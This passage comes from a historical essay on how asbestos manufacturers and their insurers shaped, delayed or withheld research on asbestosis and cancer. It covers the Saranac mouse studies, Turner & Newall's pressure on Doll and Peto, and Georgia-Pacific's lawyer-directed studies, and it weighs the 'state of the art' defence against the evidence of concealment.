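A second accusation against Needleman led to an inquiry at the National Institutes of Health in 1991. According to Kovarik, a law firm that represented Ethyl suggested the inquiry, which vindicated Needleman's methods and conclusions. By then researchers in other countries had repeated his findings and leaded gasoline had almost disappeared from American roads, so the inquiry could do little to keep it on sale. Needleman worried more that younger scientists with less secure jobs might see what had happened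 to him and decide not to study the harm done by a commercial product.

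## How asbestos companies kept findings from workers and the public

Kehoe published his findings on lead, but his experiments could not have revealed any harm subtler than visible poisoning. By contrast, the asbestos manufacturers' own doctors, and a laboratory the manufacturers paid, found scarred lungs and, later, tumours. Company lawyers and executives then decided how much of this to tell workers and the medical profession.

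The broadest charge comes from Lilienfeld (1991), who argues in *The silence* that the industry and many of its insurers systematically gathered evidence that asbestos causes cancer and then suppressed it. The consultant Barry Castleman, the historians Geoffrey Tweedale and Jock McCulloch, and Markowitz and Rosner argue much the same. They rely heavily on company files that lawyers obtained while suing the manufacturers. More than 1,000 suits were under way when Richards (1978) described some of these files in the *Washington Post* article *New Data on Asbestos Indicate Cover-Up of Effects on Workers*. Castleman, who was advising the plaintiffs' lawyers, expected the files to become "the Pentagon Papers of the asbestos industry". Lawyers circulate the documents that help their clients, so these files may make the companies look more calculating than they usually were. Johns-Manville, the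 largest American manufacturer, denied withholding anything relevant.

### The insurer's study and the letters of 1935

In 1929, representatives of the American asbestos industry asked the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company whether asbestos dust was harming their workers. Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel published their answer, *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, in January 1935 in *Public Health Reports*, a federal government journal. They wrote that the industry had seemed quite uninformed about the disease when it first approached them.

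Anthony Lanza, the insurer's assistant medical director, had shown a draft in 1934 to two industry lawyers, one of them Vandiver Brown of Johns-Manville. New Jersey was then considering making employers compensate workers for asbestosis. According to Richards, the lawyers asked Lanza to soften his account of the danger. Brown told him that nobody wanted him to alter the scientific facts by "one jot or tittle", and asked only that he include everything favourable and not make the unfavourable parts sound worse than the circumstances justified. Lanza then lowered his estimate of the damage, and New Jersey did not add asbestosis to its list of compensable diseases for another eleven years.

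Lanza had good reason to know how common dust disease was, because in 1932 he and a colleague had surveyed 1,140 workers at one manufacturer. *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers*, a later reconstruction of that survey, reports 327 confirmed cases of dust disease, or 29 percent. Nearly two-thirds of those workers had also breathed other dusts, most often coal, so not all of the disease can be attributed to asbestos. The two doctors' conclusions are lost, but related papers suggest that they thought asbestosis was milder than silicosis, the lung disease caused by breathing quartz dust. Some of the mild language in the 1935 report may therefore have reflected Lanza's own opinion rather than a concession to the lawyers.

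Metropolitan Life had its own reasons for caution, because it insured much of the industry against workers' claims. Egilman, Bird and Lee argue in *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* (2014) that the insurer's interests did much to delay public knowledge of both asbestosis and silicosis. Egilman, like Castleman, has worked for plaintiffs.

The best-known letters date from later in 1935. The editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, whether she could now print an article on asbestosis. She reminded him that he had always asked the magazine to publish nothing on the subject "for certain obvious reasons". Five days later Simpson wrote to Brown, "I think the less said about asbestos the better off we are." Brown agreed that asbestosis should receive "a minimum of publicity".

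Simpson and Brown were discussing press coverage, and neither mentioned an unpublished result. Doctors could already read about the disease, since the British government had published its findings in 1930 and an American journal had published the medical part. But the workers who breathed the dust did not read medical journals, and coverage in a trade magazine might at least have warned the managers of smaller firms.

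### The Saranac Laboratory

Simpson also helped plan the industry's main programme of animal research. In November 1936 he wrote to the president of another firm, proposing that six companies pay the Saranac Laboratory, a centre for lung research in upstate New York, to study asbestos. He acknowledged that the fibres got into the lungs and might scar them. He wrote that the companies could decide "after the findings are made whether we wish any publication or not". He liked the idea of sending the results to doctors, provided the findings were "of the right type" and would not injure the companies. Under the final terms, the laboratory's director, LeRoy Gardner, needed the sponsors' permission to publish.

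The arrangement began to matter when Gardner found evidence of cancer, which the sponsors had not asked about. *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995) draws on Gardner's handwritten notes to argue that by 1942 Gardner had seen malignant tumours in mice that had breathed long-fibre chrysotile. Gerrit Schepers, a South African doctor, later directed the laboratory. In 1943 Gardner reported to Johns-Manville that 81.8 percent of the mice had developed cancer, a figure consistent with nine mice out of eleven.

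Gardner's mice developed tumours without asbestosis, which suggested that preventing this scarring of the lungs would not prevent cancer. Doctors who suspected that asbestos caused lung cancer were mostly counting tumours in patients whose lungs it had already scarred, so readers of their papers could hope that preventing the scarring would also prevent the cancer. Gardner's result also concerned chrysotile, the type of asbestos that nearly everyone used.

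Gardner's experiment was still weak. Eleven mice would be a very small group, and some strains of laboratory mice get lung tumours without breathing any dust. The epidemiologist Philip Enterline later argued that Gardner had seen only benign growths. Gardner planned to repeat the work with cancer-resistant mice. Schepers reports that the laboratory did so between 1951 and 1954, and that the animals breathing chrysotile were 5.7 times as likely as the controls to develop tumours.

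According to Schepers, the sponsors were frightened by the 1943 report and refused any further involvement. Gardner died in 1946 without publishing it. Harriet Hardy, an authority on occupational disease who had taught at Harvard, visited him shortly before his death. She told Richards that Gardner had shown her cats with lungs scarred by asbestos and was "very much distressed" because Johns-Manville would not let him publish.

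In September 1948 the laboratory, now under Arthur Vorwald, completed a report on the asbestos experiments, and Brown sent it to the companies for comment. One reply survives, a confidential letter from the manufacturer Keasbey & Mattison (1948). The writer told Brown that the report was "the property of those who advanced the funds" and should cover only animals. He called the tumour experiments inconclusive and wanted to remove the whole paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumour). He also accepted an invitation to lunch in Johns-Manville's boardroom on 11 November and promised to bring his copy of the report.

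In 1951 Vorwald and his colleagues published a shortened version of Gardner's work. Schepers found that they had copied Gardner's descriptions almost word for word and left out the mouse cancers.

The companies were entitled to call the experiment inconclusive, but other scientists could not repeat or criticise it because they had never heard of it. The omission hid evidence that chrysotile might cause cancer in lungs without asbestosis. Part of the danger was already public. As David Ozonoff of Boston University points out, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had concluded in 1949 that asbestosis led to lung cancer.

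Schepers also describes coming across the results by accident. The South African government had sent him to find out whether chrysotile caused cancer, and during three months at Saranac in 1949 he found Gardner's mouse slides and a file of eleven cancers in Quebec asbestos workers, nine of the lung and two mesotheliomas. He then went to Quebec and told the miners' two doctors about both. They knew of only six lung cancers among some 6,000 current workers and were astonished. Ivan Sabourin, the mining association's lawyer, told Schepers that he had carried the eleven cases to Gardner by hand, in confidence, between 1944 and 1946. Sabourin had since collected several more among retired men, because the workers had begun to ask for compensation.

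Schepers recalled that when he returned to Saranac, the slides of the mice with cancer were missing from the files. Vorwald scolded him for talking. Brown asked him to withdraw the thesis that contained his findings, and when Schepers said he had already posted a copy to Johannesburg, Brown flew to South Africa to get it back. Nobody else has confirmed these conversations, and Schepers was writing more than forty years later to defend Gardner's reputation. The plaintiffs' documents make his general account credible, but he is the only source for the flight to South Africa.

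The laboratory could also miss cancer because of how it designed a study, even if no one deleted any findings. Owens-Illinois, a glass company, paid it to test Kaylo, an insulation that was 15 percent asbestos. The staff killed groups of animals every three months to see how quickly the dust affected the lungs, and by the end few were left to develop tumours. Schepers defends the design because the sponsor wanted the earliest possible warning of any damage, but he acknowledges that the study could not establish whether Kaylo caused cancer.

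### What the companies told their workers

Johns-Manville kept medical findings even from the workers themselves. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, the head of its Canadian medical department, reported that some workers had asbestosis and did not know it. He described the disease as permanent and expected the company to compensate each of them eventually. But he wrote that as long as a man was not disabled, "he should not be told of his condition". Smith reasoned that the man could then live and work in peace, and the company would keep the benefit of his experience. Another official, Wilbur Ruff, testified that the policy covered lung cancer as well as asbestosis and lasted until 1971.

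The company's doctor had already made the diagnosis, so scientific uncertainty cannot explain this decision. A worker who knew his diagnosis could have looked for a job away from the dust.

Smith, by then retired, testified in 1976 that Johns-Manville's medical staff had proposed warning labels for its insulation in 1951 or 1952. He explained that the company had to weigh the need for a label against the serious financial implications of one that "would cut out sales" (Multinational Monitor, 1987). It did not begin labelling its products until 1964. Smith admitted publishing papers that contradicted his private warnings.

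Another manufacturer, Philip Carey, hired an outside medical consultant in 1963. When some people at the firm wondered why the industry had not recognised the link between asbestos and cancer earlier, he replied that it had, but "chose to ignore and deny" the evidence. He recommended warning labels and predicted lawsuits without them. The company ended his contract and never put warning labels on its asbestos products, which it stopped making in 1969.

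A South Carolina judge read some of these files in August 1978 and ordered a new trial for a dead insulation worker's family, who had lost their case. He saw a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s to play down the danger, "or arguably" to suppress it. He was deciding only whether the files would probably have changed the jury's verdict, and the companies appealed his ruling.

### Rochdale and Quebec

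British manufacturers had less success in stopping research on cancer. In 1953 Richard Doll, who had recently helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, began studying workers at a textile factory in Rochdale, England, owned by Turner & Newall, the country's largest asbestos company. In 1955 he concluded that 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dustier parts of the factory had about ten times the general population's risk of lung cancer.

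Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, uses Turner & Newall's archive to show that the company tried to stop Doll from publishing his study, and that he published it anyway. In revising his drafts, Doll added the suggestion that the 1931 dust rules had removed the hazard. Some historians attribute this change to pressure from the company, though he may simply have thought the evidence supported it, since few men hired after 1931 had yet been exposed for twenty years. The company did not get the bad publicity it feared, and it later invited him back.

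Doll kept quiet about the episode. In a later affidavit for the company, he stated that it had always cooperated with him and assisted him. Castleman began to piece together what had happened only about thirty years later.

The Canadian mining companies commissioned their own study through the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, which hired the Industrial Hygiene Foundation in Pittsburgh. Kenneth Smith, by then medical director of all of Johns-Manville, had suggested the study in 1956 with one of the Quebec clinic doctors. In *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners*, Braun and Walmer (1957) began with a partly justified attack on the existing literature, much of which consisted of autopsies. One British pathologist had found lung cancer in 17 of 121 men with asbestosis, but Braun and Walmer pointed out that colleagues had sent him those cases because they looked unusual.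 The cases therefore couldn't be used to estimate how often asbestos workers in general got cancer.

To fix this, they followed a defined group of miners and compared it with the general population. This was the right kind of study, but its criteria admitted men who had started work too recently. It included miners who had at least five years of exposure and were in the industry in 1950. Asbestos typically takes twenty to thirty years to cause lung cancer, so a man who started in 1945 would have had at most twelve years to develop it before the study ended in 1957. Including many such men would have diluted any excess of lung cancer among the older miners.

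The rule also left out anyone who had retired or died before 1950. Sabourin had been collecting those cases, and his first eleven dated from 1946 or earlier, so none could have entered the cohort. Men still in the industry in 1950 were healthier on average than the general population, which includes people too ill to work. Braun and Walmer found no excess of lung cancer among the miners as a whole.

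Braun and Walmer knew of a better rule, because they criticised Doll for studying only men with twenty years of exposure. They objected that this excluded men who had died sooner of other causes. But Doll was asking what happened to men after twenty years, so he compared their deaths with the number expected in the general population. In their foreword, Braun and Walmer thanked Smith and Sabourin for their help. If Schepers's account is right, Smith and Sabourin had known since 1949 that the cancers were turning up among former miners. No letter shows that anyone designed Braun and Walmer's study to miss those cancers.

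### Selikoff and the union records

Doll and the Pittsburgh researchers depended on companies for their data. Irving Selikoff, a chest physician at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, instead studied insulation workers, who cut and fitted asbestos on building sites. Their union kept careful employment records that the companies did not control, and few members left the trade, so Selikoff (1964) could trace them over decades.

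He and his colleagues followed 632 men who had joined the trade before 1943 and counted their deaths through the end of 1962. They found 45 deaths from cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lung), compared with the 6.6 expected from national death rates. Four of the men had died of mesothelioma. Smoking can explain some of the excess, since many building workers smoked, but not a nearly sevenfold difference. The men had worked with asbestos only part of the time and had never been inside an asbestos factory, where regulators had assumed the danger was.

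Selikoff presented his findings at a New York conference in October 1964, and newspapers across the country reported them. Someone at the American Brake Shoe Company sent the medical director a cutting of one article, *Medical Specialists Suspect Asbestos as a Cause of Cancer* (Blakeslee, 1964), and asked whether the company should take any action at its plants in Virginia, Mexico and France.

The manufacturers mostly answered Selikoff with the Rochdale figures. Turner & Newall's doctors used them at the conference to argue that the industry's hazards were disappearing. Doll and the company then wrote in a 1965 update that the special dangers of the work had possibly gone, but that nobody could yet say so with confidence. The company preferred to quote the first part of that statement. By 1961 only 198 of the men studied had worked in the factory for twenty years or more. Selikoff objected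 that researchers needed to follow such men for at least thirty years.

He also had information that the published studies lacked. In 1971 Hilton Lewinsohn, a Turner & Newall doctor, visited him and mentioned several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that the studies had not included. The company's previous medical officer, Bill Kerns, had resigned in 1965, appalled by the dust in its factories and angry that it would not let him publish cases of mesothelioma.

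By then the industry could no longer rely on silence. In December 1970, the month the United States created a federal workplace safety agency, manufacturers set up the Asbestos Information Association/North America to counter bad publicity and the threat of regulation. It worked with similar groups in Britain, France, Scandinavia and the Low Countries. Environmental Action's *Debunking Madison Ave* (1971) reported on a Johns-Manville advertisement that praised asbestos for protecting the public. A company representative explained why the advertisement did not mention disease: "I don't believe asbestos is hazardous to the general public." This claim was much narrower than earlier denials because it did not address whether asbestos harmed workers.

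### White asbestos and "controlled use"

Once nobody could deny that asbestos caused cancer, the producers pointed out that chrysotile clears from the lungs faster than crocidolite and amosite, and blamed those two types for most mesotheliomas. They argued that a factory with good dust control could therefore use chrysotile safely, which they call "controlled use".

In the early 1960s Turner & Newall blamed crocidolite for mesothelioma and denied using any at its Rochdale factory. But workers there, who had handled mainly chrysotile, were dying of the disease. Tweedale writes that as evidence from the factory accumulated, the company began to find records showing that it had used small amounts of crocidolite. The records may well have been genuine, and even a little crocidolite could have caused some of the deaths, but the company announced its discovery only once it needed another explanation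 for them.

Julian Peto, a young statistician who had joined Doll's unit at Oxford in 1974, was doing most of the new analysis. He and Doll agreed to publish nothing without Turner & Newall's approval. In 1977 the *Sunday Times* reported preliminary figures on lung cancer that Peto had presented in America. The company threatened to end the survey, and Doll apologised and promised it would not happen again. Later that year Peto sent the company a draft paper. Its managers wanted him to delete a passage on how chrysotile travels to the lining of the lung, or to present it as speculation, and they disputed his estimates of past dust levels.

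They also considered refusing permission, but one manager thought that would do "more harm than good". Peto kept the passage and his estimates, accepted some smaller changes, and published in the *Lancet* in 1978. His results discredited the limit of two fibres per cubic centimetre of air that British factories had treated as safe for almost a decade. He privately thought the limit was "wildly wrong", but later said he had criticised it "far too obliquely" in the paper. A company that supplies the data can evidently influence a paper's tone even when it cannot change the results.

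The producers' claim that chrysotile is less dangerous than other types of asbestos has more support than their claim that it is safe. John Dement of Duke University, who has studied asbestos for forty years and testified for plaintiffs, accepts that chrysotile may be less likely to cause mesothelioma. But he sees no meaningful difference for lung cancer, which kills more asbestos workers. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* reports that American health agencies consider no type of asbestos and no level of exposure safe.

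Even if the claim about factories were correct, it would not cover most people who handle asbestos, because they work elsewhere. In the 1970s Selikoff's group measured the air around workers sanding joint compound, the putty used to fill gaps between sheets of plasterboard. The compound contained only a few percent chrysotile, yet fibre counts reached twelve times the legal limit. Builders who cut asbestos-cement roofing sheets with power saws face a similar problem. A manufacturer cannot control conditions on a building site as it can in its own factory, where it can install fans.

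Essentially all the asbestos now on sale is chrysotile, so the trade depends on this defence. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* argues that producers use disputes over fibre types, viruses and genetics to obscure the illness their product causes. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* says their campaign for "safe use" has prevented bans in several countries. Opponents of the industry wrote both works. Governments that still allow asbestos also have jobs and cheap roofing to consider.

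### Georgia-Pacific's research programme

Georgia-Pacific, an American building-products company, sold joint compound containing chrysotile asbestos until 1977 and supported the federal ban on such products that took effect the following year. By 2005 it faced more than 60,000 legal claims and nearly $1 billion in liability. In 2013 the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, used court records to describe how the company responded.

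Georgia-Pacific's litigation lawyer, John Childs, hired the company's head of toxicology, Stewart Holm, for a separate confidential job. Holm, who had never worked on asbestos, was to arrange research on joint compound under the lawyers' direction and mark his papers as privileged, which in American law normally keeps them from the other side in a lawsuit. The company paid 18 scientists a total of $6 million, and they published 13 articles in scientific journals from 2008 onwards. A company lawyer commented on manuscripts before publication.

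Consultants remade the old compound from its recipe because Holm could find no usable amount of the original. Some of them sanded it and reported that measurements from the 1970s had probably overstated the amount of dust. David Bernstein, a toxicologist who had worked for the tobacco industry, supervised tests on rats in Switzerland. In the pilot study, three groups of 14 rats spent six hours a day for five days breathing clean air, chrysotile, or chrysotile mixed with dust from the compound. The lungs of the rats that breathed only chrysotile looked the same as those of the rats that breathed clean air.

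A test of this kind can show how fast fibres leave the lungs but not whether they cause cancer, because five days of exposure gives tumours too little chance to develop. Holm admitted under oath that the preferred method was a two-year study, which a government panel that included Bernstein had endorsed in the 1990s. On his lawyer's advice, he declined to explain why the company had not paid for one. Bernstein had taken part in a longer study of insulation fibres in rats around 1990. For comparison, his team needed a substance that was sure to harm the rats, and they chose chrysotile. The rats that breathed it developed scarred lungs, mesothelioma and more lung tumours.

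The first article on the rats described the research as "sponsored by a grant" from Georgia-Pacific, but Bernstein was working under contract at an hourly rate, and the company paid him about $850,000 in all. The first four papers did not mention that he had also testified for the company in court. In 2011, after three days of questioning by a plaintiff's lawyer, Holm sent the journal a clarification saying that the company had commissioned the studies in response to lawsuits. The journal's publisher apologised to readers.

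Georgia-Pacific replied that it had disclosed its role and that independent reviewers had judged the papers. Fred Boelter, one of the consultants on dust levels, said his work had filled a real gap and that he did not care which side he was working for. Neither reply addresses the secrecy, because peer reviewers see only the papers a sponsor submits. In June 2013 a New York appeals court ruled unanimously that the internal communications "could have been in furtherance of a fraud" and ordered the company, which denied any fraud, to show them to a judge.

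The company's articles came three decades after the product had left American shops, too late to help sell it, but other companies were still selling the mineral. The International Chrysotile Association, which represents asbestos producers, paid Bernstein about $200,000 for a review of the evidence. He concluded that chrysotile was nearly harmless under controlled conditions, and the association sent his review to health authorities that doubted it.

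## The case that the risk was uncertain or openly accepted

Some historians and scientists think the charges against the manufacturers depend on hindsight. *Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998) argues this about the first British asbestos rules. Philip Enterline, an American epidemiologist, reviewed what scientists wrote about asbestos and cancer between 1934 and 1965, and concluded that they were slow to agree largely because they lacked experiments and population studies.

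Manufacturers use the same reasoning in court when they raise the state-of-the-art defence, which argues that a maker should be judged by what was known at the time. American judges have limited this defence. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled for an insulation worker, Clarence Borel, and held that manufacturers must know what an expert in their field would know and must test their products. In 1982 New Jersey's supreme court barred the defence entirely in strict-liability claims that asbestos makers had failed to warn of the dangers. Under the Borel rule, a company can't plead ignorance of results in its own files or of dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed.

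The defenders have ties to the industry, and many of the critics have ties to plaintiffs. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to his critics, Bartrip writes that Turner & Newall gave him support and unrestricted access to its archive. Tweedale used the company's archive for *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust* and judged the firm far more harshly.

### Asbestosis and the British rules of 1931

Bartrip's best argument concerns asbestosis, which the British government investigated and described in public. He grants that factory inspectors mentioned asbestos dust from 1898 onwards, but only briefly. The passage in the 1899 report takes up less than six lines of a 536-page volume. The main textbooks on occupational disease hardly mentioned asbestos. The industry had only 3,762 workers in 1921, those who fell sick tended to leave, and doctors easily mistook asbestosis for tuberculosis.

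Officials had more evidence than this suggests. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died with scarred lungs. The Home Office then surveyed the industry and found no serious hazard, but *A Study of Pulmonary Function in Asbestosis* (Regan, 1971) reports that the survey examined only 40 workers. In 1912 a Sheffield professor, J. M. Beattie, showed in experiments for the Home Office that asbestos dust scarred the lungs of guinea pigs. Inspectors investigated again in 1917, decided that no further action was possible, and never published their results. Thomas Legge, a medical inspector of factories for 28 years, later wrote that opportunities for prevention had been "badly missed". Bartrip reads this as the ordinary regret of a man looking back on his career.

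The government ordered a survey in 1928, after a Glasgow hospital treated an asbestos worker with scarred lungs and no tuberculosis. Merewether and Price published the results in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930). Merewether estimated that about 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. He examined 374 of them and excluded 11 whose earlier work in other dusty trades might have scarred their lungs. He found definite scarring in 95 of the remaining 363 (26 percent).

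| Years in the industry | Workers examined | With scarred lungs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Merewether had deliberately chosen many long-serving workers, so 26 percent was too high for the workforce as a whole. His corrected rate was slightly under 1 in 8 overall, and slightly under 1 in 3 among people with at least five years in the industry. But he examined almost nobody who was off work, so he missed people whom the disease had already driven out. Of the 775 workers whose staff records he had, 483 had been in the industry for less than five years, so a manager looking around such a factory would mostly have seen people who had not been there long enough to fall ill.

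The rules followed quickly. Merewether and Price reported in March 1930, inspectors met the manufacturers that July, and the Home Office issued the rules on 31 December 1931. Employers had to control dust with exhaust ventilation or, for some tasks, breathing apparatus. The Trades Union Congress, which represented British unions, commented on the draft. Its medical adviser was Legge, who had resigned from the inspectorate because the government would not ban lead paint. He praised the manufacturers' cooperation and thought the rules might almost eliminate the disease. Bartrip concludes that everyone involved acted promptly and in good faith.

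Two of Bartrip's critics, the physician Morris Greenberg and the law professor Nick Wikeley, think officials settled the main terms with the companies before the unions saw them. Bartrip answers that the companies, too, won only minor changes to the inspectors' draft. But he also quotes the official in charge, Duncan Wilson, who wrote that the draft was "based mainly on the agreements" with the employers.

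The greatest weakness of the rules was the level of dust that they allowed. A committee of two inspectors and three company representatives took flyer spinning, one of the less dusty jobs, as its "dust datum". Only processes dustier than that would need special ventilation. Merewether had written that factories needed to get the dust *below* the level in spinning, and his own figures show why:

| | Spinning and similar work | Dustier work |
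|---|---|---|
| 5–14 years in the industry | 4 of 70 scarred | 53 of 137 scarred |
| 15 years or more | 8 of 17 scarred | 19 of 27 scarred |

Spinners developed the disease later than other workers, but nearly half of those with long service had it. Some of them may have breathed heavier dust in earlier jobs, and the committee had in mind a spinning room in good general condition. Even so, it set its safe level close to the conditions these spinners had worked in. The TUC asked the Home Office to apply the rules to every textile process, including flyer spinning. Wilson refused because he thought this was unnecessary and certain to provoke objections from employers.

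The rules also left out work on board ships, so shipyard insulators had no protection. The TUC wanted compulsory ventilation for ship refitting, but Wilson called it impractical.

Bartrip accepts that the rules covered too few people and allowed too much dust. He argues that nobody could have known this in the 1930s, because nobody had yet suggested that light exposure was dangerous. His argument is fair for mesothelioma, which researchers did not firmly link to asbestos until the 1960s, but weaker for asbestosis, because anyone who read Merewether's figures could see that moderate dust scarred lungs over time.

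Bartrip argues that the rules worked, noting that inspectors recorded 18 asbestosis deaths in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, although asbestos imports had grown more than sevenfold. But asbestosis develops so slowly that most of those who died in 1957 had been exposed when the industry was smaller, so comparing their deaths with 1957 imports makes the rules look more effective than they were. The rules probably did help in the worst factories. Merewether wrote in 1942 that workers no longer died after very short exposure, though he added that there was "a long way to go yet".

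### Evidence on cancer before 1955

Until Doll's study of 1955, doctors relied mostly on case reports and autopsies, with no proper comparison group. Most doctors before 1950 did not consider smoking a major cause of lung cancer, so they seldom recorded whether a patient smoked. Many patients also had tuberculosis, which itself scars the lungs and killed some workers before they reached the age at which lung cancer is common.

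The best early figures came from Merewether, who, according to Schepers, reported in 1947 that 13.2 percent of people with asbestosis had developed cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 1.32 percent of people with silicosis. Smoking cannot easily explain a tenfold difference, since many workers with silicosis smoked too. The comparison also removes some of the doubt about tuberculosis, which was especially common in people with silicosis. But Merewether compared only people who already had a diagnosed lung disease, so he could not show whether asbestos caused cancer in unscarred lungs.

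American scientists could also have paid more attention to Germany, which in 1943 recognised lung cancer with asbestosis as an occupational disease. Enterline thought they discounted German research during and after the war.

The industry hid some of the evidence. According to Schepers, the Saranac Laboratory's file of cancers in Quebec asbestos workers began with the eleven cases the mining association's lawyer had delivered and eventually held more than 70. In 1958 Daniel Braun and a colleague published their study of the Quebec miners, which counted 19 cancers, none from that file. Schepers thinks they probably did not know the file existed. No one else has confirmed his figure, but if it is right, the study left out more than three-quarters of the known cases.

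But researchers could not have produced strong statistics on cancer in the 1930s even if the companies had published everything. The cancers take decades to appear, and only 17 of the 775 workers in Merewether's staff records had been in the industry for twenty years. By 1950 many more workers had been there that long, and mining companies and manufacturers had the employment records needed to trace them.

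### Gardner's eleven mice

Enterline and Schepers disagreed about how much one unpublished experiment had proved. LeRoy Gardner had found tumours in nine of 11 mice that breathed chrysotile at the Saranac Laboratory. By Schepers's account, Enterline argued in a 1993 letter to a medical journal that these were only adenomas, which are benign. He also took Gardner's request to the US National Cancer Institute for money to extend the work as a sign that Gardner doubted his own result. Schepers replied that most of the tumours were malignant and that scientists often repeat work they believe in. Gardner had also wanted to add a control group, which his first experiment lacked.

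Schepers printed Gardner's handwritten notes on the mice, and they do not fully support either man:

- One mouse had an unmistakable cancer, which filled most of its left lung and had spread to the liver and spleen.
- Three had growths that may have been malignant. Gardner put a question mark after one diagnosis and called another growth "debatable". The third mouse had a lung tumour and many masses in its abdomen.
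- Five had growths that he described as adenomas or something similar.

So at most four of the nine tumours were malignant, but at least one was far more serious than an adenoma.

Gardner calculated that tumours were six times as common in these mice as in the laboratory's other mice of the same kind. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 11 animals. But mice develop more tumours as they age, and some of these mice lived for two years. If the other mice had died younger, they would have had fewer tumours for that reason alone. Nobody can check what the tumours were, because the slides disappeared.

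The repeat experiment that began in 1951 was much better designed. The laboratory had 179 mice breathe chrysotile and kept 181 in clean air. After 14 months, 9.5 percent of the exposed mice (about 17) and 5.5 percent of the others (about 10) had tumours, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference then grew to the final figure of 5.7 times, which Schepers took from the laboratory's statistician. Schepers could not check what kinds of tumours they were, because Arthur Vorwald, the previous director, had taken the slides and records with him to another university. Schepers urged Vorwald to publish the study, but he never did.

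A company could reasonably have doubted Gardner's result in 1943, but it should have investigated further, at least under the standard that the court later applied to Borel's case. The Quebec mining companies eventually paid for a better experiment, and its result left them much less reason for doubt. Other scientists could not take that result into account, so the published knowledge that the state-of-the-art defence relies on was incomplete partly because of the industry's own choices.

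### Benefits and exposure limits

The defenders also argue that governments and consumers knew of the risk and chose to accept it for fire protection and better engines. Legge's view is good evidence for this because he had resigned his post over lead paint, which had suitable substitutes. In 1931 he wrote that asbestos had no suitable alternative, though he believed that no type of it was comparatively harmless. Military officials accepted the danger too. In 1941 Commander C. S. Stephenson, a US Navy medical officer, told the Navy's surgeon general that the Navy was not protecting its asbestos workers as it should.

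Leaded gasoline fits this argument in part. The government's 1926 committee had outside experts and public money, reported what its short study showed, and asked for more research. Motorists kept buying the fuel after newspapers covered the refinery deaths, but they had read about factory workers handling the concentrated liquid, not about exhaust slowly harming their own children. Shipyard workers were no better informed about asbestos. A navy that weighed the danger of fire against lung disease was accepting the risk mainly on other people's behalf.

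Officials believed that exposure limits made it reasonable to keep using asbestos. In 1938 the US Public Health Service tentatively proposed a limit of 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air, after a survey of asbestos textile workers. In 1968 British industrial hygienists recommended a limit of two fibres per cubic centimetre, which they expected to hold the risk of early asbestosis to about 1 percent over a fifty-year working life. They based this on data from Turner & Newall's Rochdale factory. *The British approach to asbestos standard setting* (Greenberg, 2004) found that British standards were at first meant to prevent asbestosis and only later to reduce cancers to an acceptable level.

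A limit designed to prevent asbestosis gives poor protection against cancer. Asbestosis scars the lungs, and a person has to inhale a lot of dust before the scarring becomes disabling, so a moderate reduction in dust can prevent most severe cases. But the risk of lung cancer rises roughly in proportion to the total asbestos inhaled, so workers who breathe half as much dust still have about half the extra risk. Some workers whom the limits saved from dying early of asbestosis would also have lived long enough to develop cancer.

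The mice in the 1951 experiment breathed chrysotile at about the American exposure limit. If Schepers's figures are right, the laboratory had evidence by the mid-1950s that a limit designed to prevent asbestosis might not prevent cancer.

### Knowledge, concealment and longer sales

Both sides can accept that asbestosis was public knowledge in Britain from 1930, that the first rules were too weak, and that the published evidence on cancer was much more limited before 1955 than after 1964. They can also accept that some American companies withheld medical findings. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating three separate claims as one: that the makers knew of the harm, that they hid what they knew, and that hiding it prolonged sales.

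Asbestos manufacturers certainly knew about asbestosis by the early 1930s. Johns-Manville had a serious but inconclusive warning about cancer in 1943. GM and Ethyl knew that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill and that several scientists feared slow poisoning from exhaust. No document shows that they knew ordinary exposure was lowering children's intelligence, and nobody had good evidence that it was before the 1970s.

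The evidence of concealment is also stronger for asbestos. Johns-Manville did not tell sick workers their diagnoses, and the published version of Gardner's work left out the tumours. Bartrip's defence of British firms in the 1930s does not answer either charge. His *Rejoinder* lists Doll's 1955 study among the research that Turner & Newall assisted, but Tweedale later showed from the archive that the company had tried to stop Doll from publishing it. The lead companies hid less. Midgley made a false claim about alternatives to TEL, and Ethyl obtained a veto over a government report, but Kehoe published his results and defended them openly.

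Nobody has shown how much longer concealment kept either product on sale, and some evidence suggests that publicity alone would not have stopped the trade. Britain imported about 19,000 tons of asbestos a year for its own use in the 1920s. In 1973, more than forty years after Merewether's report, it imported 190,000 tonnes. American consumption kept rising for nine years after newspapers reported Selikoff's findings on cancer. If the industry had published Gardner's finding of tumours in mice in 1943, the shipyards would almost certainly have kept using asbestos until the war ended. But other laboratories could have repeated his experiment, and epidemiologists might have studied the insulators' union records in the early 1950s instead of the 1960s. That could have brought the decline forward by about ten years, though this is a guess.

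Concealment could also do harm without adding a day to sales, because men who did not know they had asbestosis stayed in dusty jobs.

For lead, control over research probably mattered more than concealment. Randolph Byers found behaviour problems in lead-poisoned children in 1943, 36 years before Needleman published his study of milk teeth. Independent researchers with steady funding might have followed up Byers's finding much sooner. But they would still have needed to measure small amounts of lead reliably, which most laboratories could not do until after Patterson showed how badly contamination distorted their results.

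## How regulation was delayed and what finally ended sales

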